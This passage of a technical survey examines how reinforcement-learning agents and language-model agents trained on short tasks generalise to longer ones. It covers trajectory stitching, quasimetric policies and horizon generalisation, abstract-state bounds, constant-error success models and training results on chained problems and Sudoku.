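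Using a larger dataset is also a different remedy from using a larger network. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested offline algorithms on complex simulated robot tasks with up to a billion transitions, 1,000 times the usual number. It reports that several leading algorithms either failed or needed an excessive amount of data. The failures included both TD methods and CRL.

### Should supervised methods stitch?

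These results do not refute Ghugare and colleagues. Their lemma shows that a network isn't guaranteed to get a missing pair right, but it may still do so. They predicted failure for policies that imitate recorded actions, whereas Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested critics and let the agents choose their own actions in training. Unlike training on a fixed dataset, this meant that an exploring agent could occasionally drop a box in the diagonal quarter, so the training data may have contained a few of the pairs that the tasks were designed to exclude.

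The box experiments do undermine the broader belief that stitching requires TD updates. A network represents each state as a list of numbers, and similarities between these lists can produce some of the stitching. Suppose an imitation policy has learned to go up from state 2 when the goal is 3. If the network represents 3 and 4 similarly, because one often leads to the other, the policy will also tend to go up from 2 when the goal is 4. If the policy were instead a table with a separate entry for each state and goal, learning about (2, 3) would not affect (2, 4).

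Lawson and colleagues tested this idea on imitation. They trained a network both to imitate recorded actions and to predict its own representation of the state a random number of steps ahead. They used mazes from OGBench, a newer collection of offline tasks, in which each training trajectory spans at most four cells and the test trips are longer. The table gives success rates in per cent. In the last column, a representation learned by TD replaces self-prediction.

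| Maze | Imitation alone | With self-prediction | With a TD representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 45 | 58 | 64 |
| Ant, large | 3 | 19 | 23 |
| Humanoid, medium | 29 | 51 | 42 |
| Humanoid, large | 6 | 13 | 11 |

Self-prediction therefore recovered much of what TD offered, and did better with the humanoid, which has a more complicated body. Predicting only one step ahead helped much less. CRL's training has a drawback here because it pushes apart the representations of states from different trajectories, even when an agent could connect them.

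Ordinary TD methods did no better than imitation in the medium ant maze. Two of them scored 44% and 29%, compared with 45% for imitation and 53% for CRL. The strongest method on such tasks is HIQL, which learns values by TD and also picks nearby subgoals. It reached 93% in the same maze in the comparison by *MSPR* (2026), which attributes the result to the subgoals. HIQL also beat the planner from *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) in some ant and humanoid mazes, even though that planner uses subgoals too. The paper suggests this is because TD updates carry information about goals from one trajectory to another. These results suggest that HIQL benefits from both subgoals and TD.

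None of these approaches has solved the largest mazes. In *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026), the best method reached the goal in 10.7% of attempts in the giant ant maze, and the other six did so in 2% or fewer. When the agents saw the maze only through images, all seven methods scored 0. Crossing a giant maze can require an agent to join about eight training trajectories. Such a trip is much longer than any in the data and also pairs a start and goal in a new way, so we can't tell from a low score which of these caused the agent to fail.

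## Distant goals after training on nearby ones

Long trips are harder to learn than short ones, and recordings of them are more expensive to collect. It would therefore be useful if a robot that had practised only short trips could also make long ones. Myers and colleagues study this ability, called horizon generalisation. They point out that most earlier research on generalisation changed how a task looked or how its physics worked, but not how long it was. They keep the building the same and increase only the distance between start and goal.

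### A distance that depends on direction

A definition of "nearby" needs a measure of distance. Straight-line distance ignores walls, so the measure has to reflect travel time, which can depend on direction. If a fire door opens only from the inside, a robot might leave through it in one step and need forty steps to get back in. Myers and colleagues therefore use a quasimetric, a function d with three properties:

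- d(s, s) = 0 for every state s.
- d(s, g) > 0 whenever s and g differ.
- d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g) for every waypoint w.

The third property is the triangle inequality, meaning that going from s to g by way of w can't be shorter than the best route. An ordinary metric would also require d(s, g) = d(g, s), which fails for the fire door.

The quasimetric they use is the successor distance. Suppose an episode ends at random, with probability 1 − γ at each step, and let p(g | s) be the probability that an agent starting from s is at g when it ends. Then

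d(s, g) = min_π ln [p(g | g) / p(g | s)]

In a building without randomness, an agent that starts n steps from g must survive n extra steps, which multiplies its probability of reaching g by γⁿ. The distance is therefore n ln(1/γ), or about 0.105 per step when γ = 0.9. Minimising this distance is the same as maximising the discounted chance of reaching g.

### Planning invariance

Many agents do better with a planner, which picks a waypoint on the way to the goal and tells the agent to go there first. An agent that already acted optimally would gain nothing from this. If the lift is on the shortest route to room 80, the best next step is the same whether the robot is heading for the lift or for room 80. A policy is planning-invariant if

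π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w), where w = Plan(s, g)

The planner has to choose waypoints on a shortest route, so that d(s, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, g). The waypoints also have to be non-trivial, because every policy is invariant under a planner that returns the goal itself.

Myers and colleagues prove that this property holds for a quasimetric policy, which chooses the action a with the smallest d(s, a, g), the distance to the goal if the agent takes a first. Suppose a is the best action for reaching w. Then

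d(s, a, g) ≤ d(s, a, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, g)

No route from s to g is shorter than d(s, g), so a is also a best action for reaching g. If two routes are equally short, the policy must break the tie the same way for both goals.

### Doubling the radius

Formally, a policy generalises over the horizon if being optimal for all state-goal pairs with d(s, g) < c implies that it is optimal for pairs at any distance. This is an odd condition for a single policy, because a policy that fails on nearby goals satisfies it automatically. It is more informative about a family of policies. If every member that masters nearby goals also masters distant ones, engineers who have checked a policy on nearby goals don't need to check it on distant ones.

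Myers and colleagues prove by induction that quasimetric policies form such a family. A corridor of 17 squares, numbered 0 to 16, illustrates the proof. Suppose the robot already acts optimally from every square when the goal is one or two steps away.

1. The robot is on square 0 and its goal is square 4. Square 2 lies on the shortest route, so planning invariance makes the robot take the same action as if it were heading for square 2. It steps right.
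2. On square 1, the goal is three steps away. Square 3 is a waypoint two steps away, so the robot steps right again.
3. On square 2, the goal is two steps away, which the robot can already handle. The same argument works from any square and in either direction, so the robot is optimal on all trips of up to four steps.
4. Trips of up to eight steps now follow in the same way, with waypoints up to four steps away. Another doubling covers trips of 16 steps, the length of the corridor.

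The corridor has 272 ordered pairs of different squares, and only 62 of them are one or two steps apart. Optimal behaviour on those 62 determines optimal behaviour on the other 210. In a corridor of 1,025 squares, doubling the two-step distance nine times would be enough to cover every pair.

Without planning invariance, the argument fails at the first step. Myers and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for every goal up to H steps away but takes a wrong action for a goal H + 1 steps away. A robot that stored a separate action for each pair of start and goal could behave like this.

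The triangle inequality alone isn't enough either. Building it into a network stops the network from overestimating a long trip whose short parts it knows, but not from underestimating one. Suppose a network learns the correct distance, in steps, for trips of up to five steps but assigns a distance of 5 to every longer trip. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, but for a robot on square 4 with its goal on square 16, the network would give a distance of 5 whether the robot went left or right. The induction needs a nearby waypoint that is on a shortest route according to d. The successor distance provides one in the corridor, but a network has to learn distances that also provide one.

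### New pairs, familiar states

The proof assumes that the robot can already make all the short trips from every state. If a door sticks between squares 8 and 9 and the robot has never learned to open it, every trip through that door may fail, even if the robot does well elsewhere. The theorem is about unseen pairs of familiar states that are far apart, and Myers and colleagues say explicitly that they do not cover generalisation to completely unseen states.

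This is a strong requirement in a large building, but it is easier to meet than having to practise every long trip. As with stitching, the robot already has experience of every part of the route. Q-learning can join those parts, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that it already achieves horizon generalisation in principle. They write that the property is trivial from that point of view. They add a way to define and measure it separately, and to build part of it into a network before training.

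### Success that fades with distance

A trained network makes mistakes, so it is likely to lose some accuracy each time the distance to the goal doubles. Suppose the agent always succeeds up to some distance, which we take as 1, and each further doubling multiplies its success rate by η. Myers and colleagues call the area under the resulting curve of success rate against distance the agent's reach.

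In the worst case, the success rate drops to η as soon as the distance exceeds 1, to η² as soon as it exceeds 2, and so on. These bands have widths 1, 2, 4 and so on, which gives

Reach = 1 + η + 2η² + 4η³ + … = 1 + η(1 + 2η + 4η² + …) = 1 + η / (1 − 2η)

for η below one half. At η = 0.5, each band is twice as wide as the previous one but has half its success rate, so every band adds the same amount and the sum is infinite. It is also infinite for any larger η.

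| η | Reach | Success rate at 32 times the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.125 | 0.001% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1% |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 3% |
| 0.8 | Infinite | 33% |

The last column is η⁵, because 32 times the distance is five doublings. An agent can therefore have infinite reach and still fail on most long trips. To succeed on 90% of trips at 32 times the distance, it would need an η of about 0.98. Reach includes occasional successes at enormous distances, which may be of little use in tasks that need reliability, such as delivering parcels.

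### Grids, ants and humanoids

The first experiments used a maze on a grid. Myers and colleagues collected 3,000 random trajectories of 50 steps, which connected only 14% of start-goal pairs. One policy estimated the distance between two squares from the average time the random agent had taken to travel between them. A second policy corrected these estimates by repeatedly replacing d(s, g) with the smallest value of d(s, w) + d(w, g) over all waypoints w, until the estimates stopped changing. This correction produced nearly perfect horizon generalisation, and adding a planner brought no further benefit. The result is unsurprising because the procedure closely resembles Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

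In a harder test, with neural networks, the researchers compared several versions of CRL, the contrastive method from the box experiments, with contrastive metric distillation (CMD), a related method whose network always satisfies the triangle inequality. In the same maze, η was about 0.8 for CMD, about 0.5 for versions of CRL that measured straight-line distance between learned representations, and lower for a version with an ordinary network. Methods with a higher η also gained less from a planner, as the theory predicts. But this correlation comes from five methods trained in one maze, and three of the methods used the same kind of network.

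A policy that acted at random was the exception. It is perfectly planning-invariant because it ignores the goal and behaves the same with or without a waypoint, but it was poor at reaching even nearby goals. Myers and colleagues therefore describe planning invariance on their project page as necessary but not sufficient for horizon generalisation.

They also trained a simulated four-legged ant for 100 million steps on starts and goals at most 10 metres apart, then tested it at up to 30 metres. Both the learning algorithm and the type of network affected how well success carried over to longer distances, but no method generalised perfectly.

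Two further tests, one with an ant in an S-shaped maze and one with a humanoid, also used training goals within 10 metres. The table gives η, the fraction of the success rate that remained when the distance doubled.

| Change in distance | Ant maze, CMD | Ant maze, CRL | Humanoid, CMD | Humanoid, CRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m to 10 m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 m to 30 m | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
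| 25 m to 50 m | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The first row lies within the training range, so it doesn't measure horizon generalisation. From 15 to 30 metres, CMD was far better than CRL in the ant maze but only slightly better with the humanoid. CMD's η then fell to about a quarter in both environments. The reach formula assumes that η stays the same at every doubling, but it changed for these agents. An η above one half over a short range is therefore not evidence of infinite reach.

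Horizon generalisation may also matter to people who use temporal-difference methods, which should provide it once training has fully converged. These methods reduce the Bellman error, the mismatch between one value estimate and the estimate a step later. Myers and colleagues compared two networks not trained to reduce this error. The one that generalised better over the horizon also had the lower Bellman error throughout training. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a suitable network could help temporal-difference methods converge faster.

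### Larger mazes and a real robot

Later work tested quasimetric methods on OGBench, whose "stitch" datasets contain only short trajectories. In *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report that earlier quasimetric methods fail when the environment is random or when the recorded behaviour is far from optimal. Their method, temporal metric distillation (TMD), adds two conditions to a quasimetric network.

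The first condition is that choosing an action takes no time, so the distance from a state s to the same state with a chosen action, (s, a), is zero. The triangle inequality then gives d(s, g) ≤ d((s, a), g) for every action a. A state is therefore no farther from the goal than it is with its best action chosen, even if the recorded agent seldom took that action. The second condition makes the distance after an action agree with the distances from the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

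The table gives success rates in per cent on the stitch datasets. TMD, CMD and quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL) use quasimetric networks, while CRL does not.

| Maze | TMD | CMD | QRL | CRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, medium | 68.5 | 64.8 | 18.0 | 36.2 |
| Humanoid, large | 23.0 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Humanoid, giant | 6.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Ant, large | 37.3 | 29.0 | 18.4 | 10.8 |
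| Ant, giant | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

A quasimetric network is not enough by itself, since QRL did worse than CRL in all three humanoid mazes. TMD was the best of the four methods throughout, but it rarely reached the goal in the giant mazes. Its results were mixed in mazes with random teleporters. TMD scored 49.6% in one ant maze, against 0.2% for CMD, but in a simpler maze with a rolling ball it scored 29.3%, against 44.4% for a value-learning method without a quasimetric.

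One reason for the low scores may be that information about a distant goal has to travel back through many small updates. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, address this with larger jumps. Their method, multistep quasimetric estimation (MQE), picks a waypoint w that lies k steps later in the same recording, and moves the estimated distance as follows:

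d((s, a), g) ← k ln(1/γ) + d(w, g)

In the giant humanoid maze, MQE succeeded 26.5% of the time when it mixed one-step jumps with longer ones of varying length, 1.7% of the time with a fixed jump of 50 steps, and never with one-step jumps alone. This suggests that training still had to propagate information over long distances, even though the network had the triangle inequality built in.

Zheng and colleagues also built a "colossal" maze, 50% larger than the giant one, which can take an ant 4,000 steps to cross. The training trajectories were only 4 metres long. They compared four methods there, MQE, TMD, CRL and the subgoal method HIQL, and only MQE had a success rate above zero. But HIQL was better than MQE at moving objects when the agent had to rely on camera images.

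They then tested MQE on a real robot arm, training it on BridgeData, a collection of recordings each showing the arm performing one simple task, such as putting a banana on a plate. In the test, the arm had to place up to four objects in sequence, given only an image of the final arrangement. Other methods were competitive with MQE on single tasks but fell behind as the sequences grew longer, while MQE kept making relatively good progress. On the two hardest tasks, placing four objects and putting an object in a drawer that the robot first had to open, only MQE and one other method ever succeeded completely.

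Four tasks in a row amount to two doublings, far fewer than in the colossal maze. But the arm may have faced new states as well as a longer task, and the theorem does not cover new states. A plate that already holds three objects could be one, much like the arrangements of boxes on which agents failed in the stitching experiments.

### When distant training goals harm nearby ones

The theorem assumes that the agent has mastered nearby goals. Researchers often include distant goals in training so that these goals won't be unfamiliar in the test, but Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, found that this can make an agent worse at reaching nearby ones.

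The researchers needed to separate the difficulty of reaching a distant goal from the quality of the policy, so they gave each agent a perfect planner that supplied subgoals a fixed distance ahead. The agent then only had to reach nearby goals. They varied how distant the training goals were. In simulated tasks such as rearranging cubes, agents that imitated recorded actions got much worse as their training goals became more distant. Agents trained with reinforcement learning declined less, by an amount that depended on the algorithm.

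Zhou and colleagues explain the decline by how much a goal reveals about the next action. Suppose a robot must deliver three parcels, and the recordings show every order equally often. If the goal is the situation after the first delivery, it reveals which parcel to pick up first, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. If the goal is to have all three delivered, it reveals nothing about which to pick up first. They prove that, when the recorded policy is Markovian, this information never increases as the goal moves further into the future. A policy trained mostly on uninformative goals may learn to choose actions that depend little on any goal, including a nearby one.

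Measurements of the trained policies fit this explanation. As training goals became more distant, a small change in the goal had less effect on the chosen action, and a small change in the current state had relatively more. Mixing unrelated goals into training also reduced performance for every algorithm tested. To address this, Zhou and colleagues trained one policy on nearby goals, then trained a second policy for distant goals to match the first one's sensitivity to its inputs. This improved performance across 16 environments, especially in tasks with several objects.

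The finding strengthens the case for learning from short trips. But an agent trained only on nearby goals receives an unfamiliar input when its goal is distant, so it then needs either a planner that breaks the trip into shorter ones or a planning-invariant policy.

### Warm and cold

The quasimetric theorem requires the agent to know every state. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) studies when an agent can succeed on longer tasks that begin in states it has never visited. Its main example resembles the children's game of hot and cold. An agent searches for a goal on an infinite grid without seeing its position. After each move, it learns only whether it has moved closer to the goal ("warm") or farther away ("cold").

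Training episodes start within three steps of the goal, and test episodes start up to 50 steps away. An agent can work out which way to go from its recent moves and the signals that followed, without knowing its position. Memorising the best action for each position seen in training would not help it at the more distant ones. Mustakim and Lehnert show that distinguishing eight directions of movement is enough to find the goal in nearly the shortest possible time.

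The researchers gave the agent a fixed-length memory of recent moves and signals. They call each possible content of this memory an abstract state, because the agent treats all situations with the same content alike. They listed every memory that could arise within a fixed time from a training start and recorded how often each action was the best one, so the agent did not learn by trial and error. In the test, the agent looked up its current memory and chose among the actions in proportion to these counts. If the memory was not on the list, the agent moved at random.

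From 50 steps away, a memory of four steps worked best. With one or two steps, the agent often couldn't tell which way to go. With more than four, its memory increasingly depended on its exact position, and it encountered memories that never occur near the goal. Each extra step can multiply the number of possible memories by eight (four moves times two signals). The agent made more mistakes on longer trips, but no more per unit of distance.

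### The cost of remembering too much

Mustakim and Lehnert also prove a bound on how much reward an agent loses by using a policy learned on the training tasks. In outline, it is

loss ≤ (1 / (1 − γ)) × Σ (approximation error + out-of-distribution error)

The sum covers the situations that arise in the test under the best possible policy and under the agent's own. Approximation error arises when an abstract state groups situations that need different treatment. Out-of-distribution error arises when the same abstract state leads to different rewards or next states in the test than in training. Each error combines a mistake about rewards with a mistake about transitions, weighted by how often the situations occur.

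More abstract states can reduce the first error but leave more states for the agent to learn about. With n abstract states and T training steps, a corollary includes the term

(n − 1) / (T + n − 1)

for abstract states that appear in the test but not in training. After 1,000 training steps, this is 0.7% for eight abstract states and 80% for 4,096. Together with the approximation error, it gives a U-shaped curve, with the lowest bound at an intermediate number of states.

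The corollary treats the frequencies of abstract states in training and test as independent random draws, which is a crude model of related tasks. It also implies that more training reduces the problem, but in the warm-cold experiment the researchers had already listed every memory that could arise within the time limit, so repeating the same episodes would not have supplied the missing ones. The bound supports the claim that few abstract states can permit transfer to larger tasks, because a small upper bound guarantees a small loss. But the loss may be small even when the bound is large, so the bound does not establish Mustakim and Lehnert's suggestion that every agent needs few abstract states.

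In a second example, an agent in a long corridor sees a sign at the start pointing left or right, and then nothing until it reaches the goal. If it remembers only the sign, it can learn from short trips on both sides of the goal and succeed from any distance. But training must still cover both sides. An agent trained on only one never learns what the other sign means, so remembering that sign doesn't help.

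### Two assumptions about longer tasks

Both theories replace the assumption of a shared task distribution with an assumption about how long tasks resemble short ones, but each makes a different assumption about that resemblance.

| | Quasimetric policies | Few abstract states |
|---|---|---|
| What is new in the test | Distant pairs of familiar states | Starting states far from the goal |
| What training must cover | Nearby goals from every state | Every abstract state the test requires |
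| What links short and long tasks | Travel times obey the triangle inequality | The same recent history calls for the same action |
| Which goals the agent can pursue | Any state, given as an input | One goal, whose location is hidden |
| Who supplies the link | The network's design, plus learned distances | The designer, who chooses what to remember |

The last row matters for practical use. Researchers have trained quasimetric agents with complicated bodies and compared them with other methods. Mustakim and Lehnert experimented on small problems for which they already knew a suitable abstraction, and they leave designing an algorithm to find one to future work.

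The warm-cold lattice is also unusually uniform, because it has no walls. In a building, the robot might have to move away from room 80 to reach the only staircase, and if it always followed the "warm" signal, it would get stuck against a wall. A quasimetric agent could learn the detour, but only if it had practised short trips around the staircase.

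## Language-model agents on longer tasks

A language model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model reads a description of the situation and writes an action, such as a web search or a command. The program carries out the action and shows the model the result. Here too, developers would like training on short tasks to be enough for longer ones. Researchers measure the length of these tasks in several ways.

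### Measures of length

Suppose an office agent has to update 20 customer records, one at a time.

- **Required steps** are the fewest actions that complete the task, here 20.
- **Steps taken** are the actions the agent actually uses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a long record often reflects errors.
- **Context length** is the amount of text the model has to read at once. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats this as independent of the number of required steps, and separates both from memory that lasts between sessions.
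- **Human time** is how long a person would need for the same task.

These measures can differ widely. A run of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, can exceed 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) even though each decision is simple.

Required steps are the closest equivalent to the distance between a start and a goal. *Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the length of the shortest successful trajectory. Its agents solve Sudoku puzzles by filling at most one cell per turn, so a puzzle with 15 empty cells requires 15 turns, and the limit was 45. Early in training, agents using standard reinforcement learning usually used all 45 turns, whereas the best agent eventually averaged 15.41. Counting the steps taken instead of the steps required would have made the same task look about three times as long for the agents that reached the limit.

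### A constant chance of error

The simplest model of long tasks assumes that each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that a single error ruins the task. The success rate on a task of n steps is then

S(n) = pⁿ

An agent with 99% reliability per step completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 13% of 200-step tasks. If S(n) is the success rate on n-step tasks, then S(2n) = S(n)², so doubling the length multiplies the success rate by S(n). The agent keeps 90% of its success rate when tasks grow from 10 steps to 20, but only 37% when they grow from 100 to 200. This share is the ratio η, which falls towards zero as tasks get longer.

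Small gains in reliability also matter more than they appear to on short tests. The length at which the agent succeeds half the time is

n₅₀ = ln 2 / ln(1/p)

This is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. On a 10-step test, those two agents would score 90% and 99%.

Under this model, an agent can apply the same skill at step 150 as at step 5 and still fail most 200-step tasks. A falling success rate therefore shows that an agent has failed to generalise to longer tasks only if the rate falls faster than the model predicts from its reliability on short tasks.

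### Half-lives and human time

The same model works with time in place of steps. If the chance of failure is constant for each minute of human work, an agent has a half-life T, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed this description of AI agents in 2025, by analogy with radioactive decay. It shows how much the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time can overstate the length it can handle reliably. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would succeed on 50% of tasks that take a person ten hours, 80% of those that take about 3 hours 13 minutes, 90% of those that take an hour and a half, and 99% of those that take nine minutes.

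METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the 50% point as its main measure and calls it the time horizon. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Seven years at that rate is 12 doublings, or a factor of about 4,000. In the half-life model, the chance of failure per minute of human work must have fallen by the same factor.

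This trend spans different models, whose developers also changed the training data and methods. It shows that newer agents complete longer tasks, but not that they learned to do so from short tasks.

A curve averaged over many tasks can also hide the underlying error rates. Suppose half the tasks have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 5%. The average success rate is 46% at 100 steps and 41% at 200, so the agent keeps 90% of its success when the length doubles. It keeps only 84% when the length goes from 10 steps to 20. The agent seems more reliable on longer tasks only because nearly all of its remaining successes come from the easy half.

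### Chains of short problems

Researchers can test the constant-error model by chaining ordinary problems, so that the answer to one supplies a number needed in the next. *R-HORIZON* (2025) does this with mathematics, programming and web-search problems, and counts a mathematics chain as correct only if every answer is right. The table gives results for two reasoning models of that period on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The predictions are the single-problem success rates raised to the fifth power.

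| Model and problems | One problem | Five, predicted | Five, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% |

The model nearly fits the 2024 problems but greatly overestimates performance on the 2025 ones. Most of the additional errors on longer chains were mistakes in solving a problem, and relatively few came from passing an answer on incorrectly. The language models also often stopped before answering every question.

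Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, found an even larger shortfall with a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B. It solved 82.8% of single school word problems, so independent errors would give 57% on chains of three. It solved 20%. They suggest that long chains require skills that single problems don't, such as keeping track of intermediate results. They write the probability that everything is still correct after problem j as

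s_j = p σ_j s_{j−1}

Here p is the reliability on a single problem, and σ_j is the additional reliability needed to use earlier results at point j in the chain. If σ_j is well below 1, a model can be almost perfect on single problems and still fail on chains.

They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. They rewarded only correct final answers. The table gives success rates in per cent. The constant-error prediction uses the model's accuracy before training.

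| Chain length | Constant-error prediction | Before training | After training on shorter chains only | After training that included this length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.5 | 35.1 | 39.4 | 56.2 |
| 4 | 47.0 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 38.9 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 9.8 |

Training on single problems did little to help the model solve chains of two. But most of its improvement on chains of five came before it had trained on any chains that long, which suggests that it had learned something about chaining that carried over from shorter ones. It still failed on nine in ten chains of five.

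Training only on chains of five produced no improvement on long chains. The untrained model solved about one in 28 chains of five, so it seldom earned a reward to learn from. Motwani and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, gradually increasing the chain length reduces the number of attempts needed by an exponential factor.

The training experiments in *R-HORIZON* cover a larger jump in length. Before training, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 11.8% of chains of eight mathematics problems. Further training on single problems lowered this to 8.4%, while training on pairs raised it to 21.4% and training on chains of four raised it to 50.6%. After training on chains of four, the model solved 94.6% of single problems, and at that rate per problem it would be expected to solve about 64% of chains of eight. Training on chains of four had therefore closed much of the gap between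 predicted and actual performance on chains twice as long.

These models worked through each chain in a single long answer. They did not have to cope with an environment that changed in response to their actions.

### The same rules, more steps

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, study the effect of length in interactive tasks. They built tasks that share decision rules and reasoning but need different numbers of actions. According to the paper's conference summary, their experiments used Sudoku, the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. The labindex entry on the study, *horizon length*, lists Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, as the main model.

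Increasing the length alone made reinforcement learning severely unstable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to two problems, exploration and credit assignment.

Exploration is harder on longer tasks because the agent rarely completes one by chance. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, makes several attempts at the same task and reinforces the actions in those that score above the group's average. Suppose an untrained agent chooses a correct move 80% of the time and makes eight attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 96% if the task needs five correct moves in a row, 25% if it needs 15 and less than 0.1% if it needs 45. If all eight fail, they score the same, so the agent learns nothing from the rewards.

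Credit assignment means working out which actions caused the result. If an agent makes 49 correct moves and then a wrong one, an algorithm given only the final failure may discourage all 50.

*Agentic ESOpt* measures the difficulty with Sudoku experiments. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved at each length. Zheng and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3.5-4B separately at each length, so the results show how hard each length is to learn but don't measure how well skill transfers between lengths.

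| Training method | 5 empty cells | 10 empty cells | 15 empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 31 | 10 |
| PPO | 91 | 56 | 0 |
| GRPO, better of two configurations | 85 | 68 | 41 |
| Evolution strategies | 90 | 63 | 53 |

PPO was the best method on the shortest puzzles but solved none of the longest. Its critic had not learned useful value estimates from a reward that came only at the end. Evolution strategies, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, avoid dividing credit between turns. They make small random changes to the whole network, play complete episodes with each altered version, and move the network towards the versions that scored best. Their lead on the longest puzzles fits the credit-assignment explanation, but each test set had only 32 puzzles, so the 12.5-point lead over GRPO is a difference of four puzzles. The longer puzzles also have more empty cells and therefore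 fewer clues, which may make each move harder as well as adding moves.

### Macro actions and subgoals

Kim and colleagues recommend reducing the number of decisions in a task. One way is to use macro actions, which combine several moves, such as filling three Sudoku cells in one turn. Another is to set subgoals, such as completing one 3-by-3 block, and reward the agent for each. Both methods made training more stable and improved performance on long tasks.

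A macro action gives the agent fewer separate turns in which to go wrong and the algorithm fewer decisions to credit or blame, though the same number of cells must still be right. A subgoal brings the reward closer to the moves that led to it, so a mistake in one block doesn't have to count against correct work in another.

Agents trained this way also did better on puzzles longer than those they had trained on, without further training. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve some with 45. It also reports that macro actions worked better when the model chose how many moves to combine. It attributes the gains on longer puzzles to stable training, which makes each step more accurate. In the constant-error model, more accurate steps raise success at every length.

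The size of the jump depends on whether it is measured in cells or turns. The test puzzle has 45 empty cells, one and a half times as many as the longest training puzzle. If the agent fills three cells per turn, it trains on episodes of about seven to ten turns and needs 15 in the test. An agent that fills one cell per turn needs more turns than that, 20, for a puzzle with only 20 empty cells. Changing the available actions therefore changes the length of the task, even when the puzzle stays the same.

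According to WisPaper, agents that coped with more empty cells still struggled when a puzzle required a solving technique they had not met in training. If longer tasks tend to require new techniques, an experiment that changes only the length will overestimate how well agents handle longer tasks.

Agents can sometimes learn macro actions that the designer did not supply. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logic circuits by removing several gates in one step, which it almost never did before training. It correctly applied the two shortcuts it had learned to all 42 test circuits where they applied, even though it had not seen those combinations of variable names. This suggests that it learned a general operation rather than memorising particular strings.

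### More steps, fuller states

A longer task can also give the agent more to read at each step. Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, found that this can prevent transfer even when every action is of a familiar kind. They trained the models to imitate the correct next action using supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so they did not test exploration or credit assignment.

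Each task is a sequence of operations on tables, such as sorting or filtering rows, and each operation produces a new table. The agent sees all the tables so far and two candidate operations, only one of which is the correct next step. The researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on four-step tasks, then gave it 20 tasks at each length.

| Training and view | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
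|---|---|---|---|
| No task training, all tables visible | 2/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Four-step tasks, all tables visible | 20/20 | 5/20 | 0/20 |
| Same model, only relevant tables visible | not given | 20/20 | 18/20 |
| Trained at the tested length, all tables visible | 20/20 | 20/20 | 17/20 |

Compounding errors can't explain the drop in the second row. A model that completes 20 out of 20 short tasks might have a true success rate as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. Even at 86%, a constant error rate would give success rates of about 74% at eight steps and 55% at 16, but the observed rates were 25% and 0%.

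The third row suggests a different cause. When the researchers hid the contents of tables that the next operation didn't need, the same model completed nearly all the long tasks. On the later steps of 16-step tasks, its accuracy rose from 50.4%, about chance for a choice between two candidates, to 98.3%.

As in the warm-cold game, an agent with less to take in coped better with longer tasks. But here the evaluator used the correct next action to decide what to hide, which also gave the agent a hint. Training with only the relevant tables visible did not solve the problem either. In each of three training runs, a model trained this way on 16-step tasks completed all 50 new tasks when only the relevant tables were visible, but none when all tables were visible.

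Not all language models fail at 16 steps. A model with 27 billion parameters completed 16 out of 20 tasks of that length with everything visible and no training on these workflows. In a separate science simulation, training the same model on the shorter view improved its accuracy in both views. Nie and colleagues conclude that the pattern of transfer depends on the task and on how the observations are built.

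### When mistakes can be undone

The constant-error model assumes that one mistake ruins the task, but agents can often correct themselves. If the error rate per step is ε and the agent repairs a fraction r of its errors, the success rate becomes

S(n) = (1 − ε(1 − r))ⁿ

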